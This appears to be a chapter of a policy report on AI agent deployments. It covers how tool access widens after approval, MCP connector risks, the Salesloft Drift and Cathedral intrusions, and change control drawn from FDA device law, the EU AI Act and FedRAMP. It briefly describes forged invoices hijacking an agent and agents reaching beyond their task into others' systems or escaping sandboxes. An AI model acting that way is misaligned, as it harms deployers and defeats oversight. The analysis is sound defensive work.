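A paired certificate should lapse when the deployer gives the agent a new tool, but that only works if someone notices the tool. Most additions look too small to report. An employee connects a calendar, a supplier updates a plug-in, and after a year the deployment can reach far more than the regulator approved. Integration drift is this widening of access as people add tools and data connections after approval. Unlike misconfiguration, which is an error present at the start, it can happen even when every setting is what its owner intended and the agent's purpose hasn't changed.

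### How one connection opens many paths

A deployment's reach is everything it can get to through its tools, plus everything those tools can get to in turn. Suppose the firm with the supplier agent also runs an invoice agent, which reads invoices from a mailbox, answers suppliers' questions by email and records the amounts in a ledger. The regulator approved it with two tools, the mailbox and the ledger, and it cannot pay anyone. Months later, an employee connects the firm's shared file store so that the agent can check prices against contracts. One file is an old script containing a key to the firm's payment service.

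In the graph below, an arrow means "gives access to".

- Approved: agent → mailbox, and agent → ledger
- Added later: agent → file store
- Already there: file store → payment key → payment service → bank account

The one arrow the employee added put four more things within the agent's reach. It also gave strangers a path to the bank account, because anyone can write to the mailbox and a language model may follow instructions it finds in a message, such as a forged invoice. Before the change, a stranger could probably do no worse than cause a false ledger entry or get the agent to email out some of the ledger. A firewall that stops the agent from contacting the payment service doesn't close the new path, because the agent could email the key to someone who isn't behind that firewall.

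To calculate reach, the firm starts with the agent, adds everything one arrow away, then everything one arrow from those things, and stops when a step adds nothing:

R₀ = {agent}, and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : u → v for some u in Rₖ}.

Each arrow should also list the actions it permits, since reading a ledger is less dangerous than changing it. The calculation covers only recorded arrows. Nobody had recorded the key in the old script, so the firm has to add the file store to the graph and also search it.

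The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 tools make 10 pairs and 15 tools make 105. Leaking the payment key takes both the file store, which holds the key, and the mailbox, which can send it out. Some dangers require three tools, and 15 tools make 455 groups of three. Hyland and colleagues' rule against combining private data, untrusted content and unrestricted outside communication addresses a three-part danger of this kind.

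Most combinations of tools are harmless, but a reviewer who approves tools one at a time never checks the combinations. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the controls that AI companies describe in public documents. Code reviewers check each change an agent makes, but the documents don't name anyone who checks how many changes together affect security.

### Connectors that change after review

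Many deployments connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains how it works. The application that runs the model, called the host, connects to a server, a program that offers tools. The server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model uses the descriptions to choose which tool to call and treats them as trustworthy. A server that an employee installs on their own computer runs under the employee's identity and can use their files.

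A server's maintainer can change it after the firm has reviewed it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry where developers list MCP servers, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, the advertised details had changed for 51.1%. In 40.6%, the description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The maintainers of 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved the remote address to a different host under the same registry name. MCP does not notify users who have already installed the server.

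Many of these changes must be innocent, such as a clearer description or a move to a cheaper hosting company. But a firm that picked 15 of those 8,900 servers at random would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one that changed hosts during the registry's first year, in which case it would have had to find out why. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so the figures omit an important kind of change, in which a tool starts doing something different while its registry entry stays the same.

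Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in Kraishan's automated scan, but when Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, only 56% were real. Larger programs also produced more findings and may change more often, so the link does not prove that silent changes cause flaws. The link is still a sensible reason to inspect these servers first. Popularity is a poor substitute for inspection because a server's GitHub star rating was only weakly related to its safety.

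Many connectors are also open to anyone. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that of 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no credentials to use their tools, 29% relied on fixed keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands with no access controls. These are more worrying for a calculation of reach, because such a tool can reach whatever its machine can reach.

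Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, so a list of connectors can go out of date within a week. Both studies covered servers visible from the internet, so they would not include a careful firm's internal connectors. Excessive permissions are harder to count. Only 10 of the 42 excessive-permission findings from Kraishan's scanner that were checked by hand were real, because it is often unclear from the code whether a broad permission has any effect.

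An agent can gain new capabilities without a new connector if it can call other agents. If the invoice agent is allowed to have the supplier agent make a payment, it can in effect pay suppliers, although its own credentials have not changed. Some MCP servers pass the caller's token on to another service, whose records then attribute the action to the token's original holder. This makes it harder to tell later which program acted.

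Stored memory can let a hidden instruction cause harm long after the agent reads it. Ansari lists persistent memory among the additions that can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. An instruction hidden in an invoice in March could stay in the agent's notes and do no harm until somebody connects the file store in June. A tester in April would have seen no harm from it, and the person reviewing the new connection in June would have no reason to read old invoices.

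### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best-documented case of access through an integration involved Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft provided for other companies' websites. Many customers had used a delegated access grant to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. With this kind of grant, an administrator approves the connection once, and Drift stores a token that lets it act in the customer's account. It can then renew its access without anyone signing in again.

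A thief got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then moved to Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and stole customers' tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thief used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export Salesforce records without having to break into Salesforce, then searched those records for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

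The number of victims is uncertain. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a minute-by-minute account of the theft. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. On 14 August the thief looked up the usage limits on Cloudflare's Salesforce account, which Cloudflare believes the thief did to avoid detection. On 17 August the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The usage limits did not stop the theft, because the thief could read them and stay within them.

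Cloudflare then searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens, the keys that let programs control a customer's Cloudflare services. Customers sometimes paste keys into a support case when they ask for help. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no suspicious use of them, but the keys had created a path from a website chatbot, through the support cases, to customers' accounts. The chatbot's reach grew whenever a customer pasted in a working key, even though nobody had added a tool. A rule that requires review only for new connections would have missed this.

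Narrow permissions limited the damage. The thief could read email only in accounts specifically connected to Drift, and Google says the organisation's other accounts were out of reach. At Cloudflare, the thief took the text of support cases but no attachments. Narrower permissions might have limited the damage further, since a website chatbot probably doesn't need to export every support case.

Cloudflare could not have relied on its suppliers for a prompt warning. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not hear that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the export.

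### Cathedral and Anthropic

Attackers may get into a company's systems through its suppliers' software even when the company's own defences hold. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

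Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contact details and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws by not disclosing everything it had done. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Both articles rely on reporting by the *Washington Post*.

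The two sides disagree about how serious this was but agree on the route. Anthropic says Cathedral first tried for several days to break into its software directly and failed, which suggests that the supplier's software was the easier way in. The case involves reach more than drift, because the intrusion involved ordinary business systems, not tools added to an approved agent. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents found no path from the business systems to the weights, which is some evidence that separation works.

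Supplier chains can be longer. Tom's Hardware traces unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers. That breach followed one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to models. The LiteLLM breach allegedly involved false security credentials from another company, Delve. An inventory of only direct suppliers would have omitted LiteLLM and Delve.

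### Keeping a signed inventory

The deployer needs a current list of what the agent can use. For each tool, the inventory should give:

- the version and the address of the server
- the full text of the tool's description and the inputs it accepts
- the actions and targets that its credentials permit, and when they expire
- the outside companies and other agents it depends on
- the person who approved it

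Someone outside the team that runs the agent digitally signs the list of approved tools, so any later edit invalidates the signature. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares the live tools with the signed list at the start of each session and whenever a server sends a new tool list. The gateway blocks any tool that doesn't match, which the signature alone can't do.

The deployer should also fix the version of each tool ("pinning") so that updates can't install automatically. Kraishan recommends that the user of a server do the pinning. Since the registry doesn't keep tool definitions, the deployer has to save its own copy of each description and compare hashes to detect changes. If the server runs on someone else's machines, the deployer can pin its address and description but not its code, which the supplier can change at any time. The deployer can run its own copy instead. If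 that isn't possible, it should assume that the supplier may do anything the token permits, and limit the token's permissions accordingly.

Pinning a tool's version preserves its flaws as well as its behaviour. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the others were still awaiting fixes. If a deployer pins its versions and takes a month to approve a fix, its system remains exposed to a known flaw for that month.

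### Deciding what needs a new approval

Before connecting a tool, the deployer should calculate the agent's reach with and without it and review every target, action and path the tool would add. It should also search any new data source for keys. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote programs to do this, which looked for text that matched the pattern of a key or was random enough to be one. A firm that ran a similar search before connecting its file store would probably have found the payment key. Once the new tool is connected, the deployer should test again that forbidden actions fail, because a firewall test from before the change does not cover a server that forwards requests.

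A new approval can be required whenever the calculated reach gains a target or an action, because the old approval no longer covers the deployment. The table applies this rule to the invoice agent.

| Change | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| A fix to the ledger connector, with the same description, address and permissions | Installs it, repeats the tests and records the change |
| A new wording for a tool's description | Suspends the tool until somebody has read the new text |
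| A move of a tool's server to another host | Suspends the tool and seeks a new approval |
| A connection to the file store | Seeks a new approval |
| Permission to call the supplier agent | Seeks a new approval that counts the supplier agent's reach |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | Seeks a new approval |
| Removal of a tool or permission | Does it at once |

The last row also needs a named person. Carlucci and colleagues found that the AI companies' published frameworks specify who may expand a deployment but not who may restrict it. An employee who suspects a problem with a connector outside working hours should know who can switch it off, and that person should be able to do so without waiting for the committee that approved it.

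These triggers would not catch a customer pasting a key into a file that the agent can already read. The deployer therefore has to search its data again at regular intervals and recalculate the agent's full reach, even if nobody has reported a change.

### What strict re-approval costs

Suppose a company has 200 deployments, each with two tool changes a month, and a full review of each change takes one working day. Reviewing every change would take 400 working days a month, or about 20 full-time reviewers. If nine in ten changes don't change what the system can reach, and a program can confirm that, only 40 need a full review, which two people can handle. These numbers are hypothetical. The actual saving depends on the share of changes that don't affect reach, which a deployer can measure from its own records before it proposes a rule to the regulator.

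Delay also gives people a reason to avoid review. An employee who has to wait three weeks for a file connection may paste the contracts into the agent by hand, or run a second agent on a personal account that no inventory covers. A team that expects slow reviews might start by requesting a tool that can run any command, so that no later addition needs approval. The inventory would then stay the same for years while the agent used that tool for everything. A regulator can discourage this by assessing everything a general-purpose tool can do at the first approval, even if the team says it will use the tool for one small job.

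Security fixes are the hardest case because a deployer needs to install them quickly, but an intruder inside a supplier's systems could send out a harmful update and call it urgent. The Salesloft intruder could add users and set up automated workflows in the company's GitHub account, though nobody has reported that a harmful update resulted. A reasonable compromise is to run the fix immediately in a test copy of the deployment with dummy credentials, move it to the live agent if its behaviour and permissions match the old version's, and have a person review it within a few days.

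Cloudflare had to re-approve outside services under pressure. It disconnected all of them from Salesforce, not just Drift, and began readmitting them between 26 and 29 August with new keys and stricter controls. A security company with a large staff can do this faster than most firms. Cloudflare also began replacing the keys every week, but this gives limited protection. The thief first entered its account about four and a half days before the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in between. Even then, the new key would have gone to Drift, where the old one was stolen, and could have been stolen too. Accepting the key only from Drift's servers would probably have worked better, since the login that led to the export came from a machine at DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers.

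## Controlling later changes by deployers, with medical devices as the precedent

A deployer can also take a system outside its approval without adding a tool, by raising a payment cap or giving the agent a different job. Medical device law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. After a regulator authorises a device for a stated use, the maker may want to change it, and doctors may find other uses for it. American law controls the maker's changes closely but mostly lets doctors use the device for other purposes.

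### How US law fixes a device's use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the United States and judges each one against its intended use. A program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays needs evidence that it can detect them, even if it might also be good at spotting collapsed lungs.

*Meaning of intended uses*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Labels, advertisements, sales staff's statements and the design of the device can all be evidence of that intent, so a maker can't avoid the rule by keeping a purpose off the label and promoting it in person. However, a firm's knowledge that doctors use its device in another way does not by itself show that the firm intends that use. A distributor who sells the device for a new purpose has to supply new labelling.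 If the maker's intended use differs from the authorised one, the device can become misbranded, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to The National Law Review.

These rules bind sellers. Doctors may use a device off-label, meaning outside its authorised use, because section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code protects their authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition when treating a patient. Congress left medical practice largely to the states, which license doctors, and to the courts, which hear negligence claims. Doctors also treat many patients whose conditions no maker has studied.

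The FDA has one way to restrict a doctor's decision about how to use a device, which is to ban that specific use. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not ban an electric shock device for stopping self-harm and aggression while leaving it legal for other uses. Congress changed the law in December 2022. Under U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA can now ban a single intended use that poses an unreasonable and substantial risk. The device is then no longer legally marketed for that use, so section 396 no longer protects a doctor's decision to use it that way. An AI regulator might want a similar power to forbid one dangerous use of a model without withdrawing the model from everyone.

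### How common and how harmful off-label use is

Nobody appears to keep a national count of off-label device use. Some of the best evidence concerns coronary stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. Win and colleagues (2007) studied about 3,300 American patients who received drug-coated stents in 2004 and 2005, and found that 55% received them off-label. Within a year, 17.5% of the off-label patients had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure on the same artery, compared with 8.9% of the others.

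Off-label patients tended to have more difficult disease, which probably explains part of the gap. Marroquin and colleagues (2008) made a more useful comparison, between drug-coated and older bare-metal stents that were all used off-label. After a year, patients with drug-coated stents had no higher risk of death or heart attack and needed fewer repeat procedures. Although off-label use had worse outcomes than approved use, it may still have been the best choice available to those patients.

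For AI devices, the available figure concerns makers rather than doctors. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI devices on the American market, which found that nearly one-fifth came with descriptions of capabilities outside their authorised uses. So even makers, whom the rules do bind, often go beyond the approved use.

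### When a changed device needs a new submission

Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Of the 168 AI devices that Almarie and colleagues counted for 2024, 159 went through 510(k) and nine through De Novo.

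After a medical device is authorised, its maker must generally submit it again if a change affects the intended use or *could* significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains. The maker therefore can't release a risky change and wait to see whether it does harm. For a smaller change, the maker can record why no new submission is needed and go ahead.

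Almarie and colleagues found a median of 151 days from submission to clearance under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo. A company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA finished reviewing the last one. Partly for this reason, most makers sell a model that stays fixed. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, describes devices as generally "locked" after authorisation.

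### The predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get some changes approved in advance. Congress provided for these plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker submits the plan with its application and, once the FDA authorises both, can make the planned changes without another submission. Plans are optional and can cover any kind of device, according to the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

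The statute contains two safeguards that an AI law could copy. First, the device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a flawed product authorised by promising to fix it later. Second, a company seeking 510(k) clearance has to compare its product with the predicate device as it was before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, changes that the FDA never reviewed individually could become the baseline for the next product.

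The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) dates it to 18 August 2025. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. Both versions recommend a plan with three parts.

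The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether they will reach every device or only some sites.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will handle data, retrain, test performance and release the update for each change, and it fixes the pass marks in advance. The maker should compare the changed device with the original as well as with the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, a device could get slightly worse with every update and still pass every time.

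The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It also explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks.

The 2024 guidance illustrates the boundary with invented products, including these four.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that assesses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Using a thermal camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
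| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting enough emergencies | Claiming to predict an emergency before it begins |
| Feeding tube checker | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, by the agreed method | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

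In the ventilator example, the maker planned the change but could not test it by the planned method. Even an approved change therefore counts as unapproved if the test used was not approved. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order. Changing the plan usually also requires a new submission.

### How many AI devices have a plan

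Few makers use this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Almarie and colleagues found a higher rate for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices).

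*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, yet Almarie and colleagues counted 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024 alone. Inconsistent public records may partly explain the discrepancy. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's summary disagreed.

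Uptake is low by either count. Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was keeping makers from writing plans, so an AI regulator shouldn't assume that deployers will write good ones just because the law allows them to. The public also learns little about the plans that exist. About 72% of the plans Dabek and colleagues studied publicly reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, but the radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or set a level of performance decline that would trigger retraining.

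### One plan in use

The program Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a change control plan. Its maker, Imvaria, then used the plan to produce version 2, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the program uses the version 1 model.

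*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the test, which ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan had set the margin in advance, requiring that version 2 be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 at either detecting the disease or ruling it out.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
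|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since even the low ends of the intervals are far above −10. Both intervals include zero, so the result does not establish that version 2 is better. The test used the same patients on whom version 1 was originally validated, which makes the comparison fair but gives no information about performance at new hospitals. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

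The example shows that a company can agree a pass mark with a regulator, then change its model and test it against that mark without a second review. But allowing a margin suits accuracy better than access limits, because a single forbidden action that succeeds may cause all the harm.

### The European Union's version

Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act similarly defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. This purpose is determined from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider can therefore write an external limit into the intended purpose, for instance by specifying that an agent must run without permission to send email.

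Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment of a high-risk system, even if the current deployer keeps using it. For many listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so a new assessment in Europe can involve much less outside scrutiny than a new FDA submission.

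Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented, which is close to an American change control plan. But the exemption is written for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Raising an agent's payment cap involves no learning, so a provider planning such a change would do better to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the provider's description of future changes must be. A provider might write "the deployer may adjust spending limits as required" and argue that it had planned every later increase. A regulator should reject that wording, because nobody can test a change of unknown size.

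The EU has also proposed adding change control plans to its separate medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects that such plans cover only changes a maker can anticipate when applying for approval, which is often impossible for innovative AI. The objection is correct, but regulators should want this limit, because a change whose effects nobody can predict should get another review.

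The biggest difference from American device law is how the Act treats users. Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system
- it substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the firm uses its supplier agent to rank job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the firm takes on a provider's duties for that system. The original provider must generally cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one. By contrast, a doctor who uses a medical device off-label does not become its manufacturer.

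The same rule can apply when a deployer loosens a limit. If a provider blocked a recruitment agent from sending email to keep a person in charge of rejections, a deployer that lets the agent send email removes an oversight measure. Unless the provider had planned for this, the change is probably a substantial modification, which makes the deployer responsible for the result.

### A short plan for the supplier agent

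The firm could adapt the American format to its supplier agent. The approval covers one use, paying invoices from suppliers on the firm's list. It names one model version and one bank account, and it records the agent's compute quota, its firewall rules and a payment cap of £10,000 a month. The plan's description of modifications might read as follows.

| Category | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
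| Allowed freely | Lower the payment cap or compute quota, shorten the life of tokens, or remove a supplier | Record it the same day and confirm that permitted payments still work |
| Allowed freely | Change the layout of the agent's reports | Record it |
| Allowed after a test | Raise the payment cap to £15,000 for December | The bank refuses a test payment above the new cap, and restores the old cap on 1 January |
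| Allowed after a test | Raise the compute quota to no more than twice the original figure | The agent fails to escape its sandbox at the higher quota |
| Allowed after a test | Add a supplier, up to 60 in total | Two employees confirm the bank details by phone, and the agent still can't edit them |
| Allowed after a test | Install a security fix | Every forbidden action still fails, first in a test copy and then in the live system |
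| Voids the approval | Raise the cap above £15,000, or keep the December cap into January | The agent stops until the regulator approves the change |
| Voids the approval | Let the agent add suppliers or change their bank details | As above |
| Voids the approval | Use the agent for wages, refunds or anything else outside the approved use | As above |
| Voids the approval | Replace the model | As above |
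| Voids the approval | Let the agent, or the team that runs it, change its limits | As above |

The rule on reach in the previous section also applies to new tools and data connections. The plan exempts only new suppliers. Each new supplier is strictly a new target, but asking the regulator about every one would be impractical.

Even changes that deployers can make freely need to be checked afterwards, because an agent that can't finish its task may turn to other people's systems, as some of Anthropic's models did.

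The modification protocol for a change that needs a test could have five steps:

1. An employee identifies the line of the plan that allows the change.
2. Somebody outside the team that runs the agent makes the change in a test copy.
3. A tester confirms that every forbidden action fails and every permitted action works.
4. The firm applies the change to the live system, reads the setting back and repeats the tests that are safe to run there.
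5. If any test fails, the firm restores the old setting and stops the agent until it finds the cause.

For the impact assessment, the firm calculates what the changes could cost. The December increase raises the maximum the agent could wrongly pay out in a year from £120,000 to £125,000. Doubling the compute quota doesn't change the cap, but it gives the agent more opportunity to look for a way around it. Together, the changes would give the agent more time to search in the month when getting around the cap could cost the most, so the plan should forbid the firm from raising the quota in December.

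Every limit in the plan is set relative to the original figure, for the same reason that the FDA uses the original device as its point of comparison. If the firm could instead raise the cap by 10% a month from its current level, each increase would look small, but after a year the cap would be £10,000 × 1.1¹², or about £31,400.

The firm also needs a way to handle invoices above the cap, such as having a clerk pay a £12,000 invoice by hand. Otherwise, somebody will be tempted to raise the cap temporarily.

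### Where the analogy fails

American device law permits off-label use because a doctor decides on it for one patient at a time. The doctor has trained for years and holds a licence that a medical board can take away. An office manager who gives an agent a new job may have no comparable training or licence, and the agent may carry out the manager's decision thousands of times. If an AI law regulated only the developer's label and left deployers as free as doctors, a deployer could lawfully remove the limits on which the approval depended. The AI Act is the better model because it can make the deployer responsible for such changes.

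There is a case for giving deployers some of the doctor's freedom to go beyond approved uses. The stent studies suggest that an unapproved use can be better than the alternative, and no developer can foresee every sensible use of a general model. External limits make this freedom safer than a label does, because people can ignore a label, but the bank's cap applies whatever job the agent is doing. For example, a regulator could let the firm use its agent to look for duplicate invoices if the agent needed no new permissions and a person checked the results. The regulator would still need to restrict uses that are harmful even with the same permissions, such as letting the agent decide which suppliers to drop.

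Medical devices also have narrow uses. Fibresolve is used for one question about one disease, and researchers can compare its results with confirmed diagnoses. No such test exists for everything a general agent might do with a mailbox and a bank account. The supplier agent's plan avoids this problem by relying mostly on permitted actions and amounts, which the firm can test. The plan does not show that the agent pays the right invoices, so the firm needs separate evidence of accuracy, much as Imvaria did.

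The most serious difference is how easily the user can change the product. A hospital generally can't retrain the software it buys, and the maker has to build, test and release an update before it reaches any patient. Most of the supplier agent's limits are settings that the firm can change in a minute, without the developer's help. The threat of seizure or an injunction works on manufacturers partly because they keep records and release updates in an orderly way. A deployer might depart from its plan and change the setting back before a regulator found out.

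A plan for an AI deployment therefore has to make unapproved changes difficult as well as unlawful. The bank could require two people from outside the agent's team to approve any increase in the cap, then wait 24 hours before applying it, while letting decreases take effect at once. The firm could set up the same controls for its firewall and credential service, but it owns those and could also remove the controls. The bank's limit is stronger evidence because the firm can't change it alone.

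## Certifying the deployment environment and checking it continuously

The bank's approval rule makes it hard for the firm to raise the supplier agent's payment cap without anyone noticing. Most of the agent's other limits are on machines the firm controls, and a regulator who approved them in January can't tell in June whether they are still in place. The certificate therefore has to describe the environment precisely enough for someone to check it again, and the law has to specify who checks it and how often.

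### What the certificate would contain

The environment half of a paired certificate needs four parts.

| Part | What the firm submits for the supplier agent | What the regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared configuration | Agent software, signed tool inventory, firewall rules, token permissions, compute quota and payment cap | Compare it line by line with the live settings |
| Test results | A dated refusal for each forbidden action, beside a permitted action that worked | Repeat any test without warning |
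| Named owners | For each limit, one person who may change it and another who checks it | Ask them to explain a difference |
| Duty to report changes | A notice of every change that the change control plan doesn't already allow | Order a new test or suspend the certificate |

The declared configuration should be in a format that a program can read. A program can compare a list of two permitted addresses with the live firewall every hour, but it can't easily check a paragraph stating that the firm restricts outbound traffic.

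The check results should go to storage that the firm can't edit, and the certificate should lapse if they stop arriving. Otherwise the firm could hide a loosened limit by switching off the program that checks for it. Singh and colleagues include corruption of the evidence in their threat model for sandboxes, and the same threat applies here because an administrator or agent that can edit the log can make any check appear to pass.

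### FedRAMP as a working model

The US government already certifies environments on a large scale. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services once so that each federal agency doesn't have to repeat the full assessment. The Obama administration created it to support a 2011 policy of moving agencies to the cloud, according to the news organisation ProPublica. A FedRAMP certificate covers how securely a service handles government data, not what an AI model can do, but it depends on many of the same controls that would limit a model, such as firewalls and permissions.

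Under FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, providers had to share scans of their systems at least monthly and an independent assessor's scans at least yearly, which FedRAMP called "continuous monitoring". *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that FedRAMP has since criticised the practice as effectively requiring only periodic vulnerability scans. Such scans look mainly for known software flaws. The permission that let an intruder read Capital One's files was not a flaw of that kind, so a provider could have scanned every month and missed it.

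FedRAMP's 20x reform measures outcomes through "Key Security Indicators" instead of relying on written descriptions. Its current rules date from 24 June 2026 and define four classes, from A (entry level) to D (most demanding).

To apply, a provider submits a package that includes an overview, a record of its security decisions and a real or sample progress report. FedRAMP (2026) requires the provider to have checked the package against the live service within the previous seven days. For Classes B to D, an independent assessor must also have examined the service within the previous three months. The provider is accountable for everything in the package, including anything an assessor or outside tool supplied.

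FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) calls for two kinds of evidence about each measure. For example, if the provider's documents mention a firewall, the provider first shows that the blocking rules are in place, then that the firewall actually blocks traffic. This resembles the pre-launch test described earlier.

Under FedRAMP 20x, an independent assessor must still cover every indicator at least once a year from Class B upwards, but providers must run their own checks much more often. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires a Class B provider to check its machines at least every seven days and a Class C provider every three. Class C providers also need at least two automated methods for each indicator and 6 months of past results, while Class D providers need four methods and 18 months of results. A new service may start building that record after certification.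 The record would show if a limit had been loose for a week, whereas a yearly audit shows only the state of the service on the day of the visit.

Two of the detection rules would suit an AI law particularly well. An out-of-date statement in the provider's security record counts as a vulnerability, even if the live setting is safe. A failure in the checking process also counts as one, so a deployer under such rules would have to repair a broken checker just as it would a broken firewall.

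FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) has providers report to the agencies less often, every three months, on past and planned changes, incidents, and, for most classes, vulnerabilities they have decided to accept. Each agency using the service must read the report and consider whether the changes alter the risk it agreed to. FedRAMP asks providers to avoid the obvious dates in each quarter, because hundreds of reports in the same week would overwhelm the agencies. An AI regulator would have the same problem if every deployment sent it a report, so software would have to read most of them and pass only the exceptions to people.

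### What 20x has produced so far

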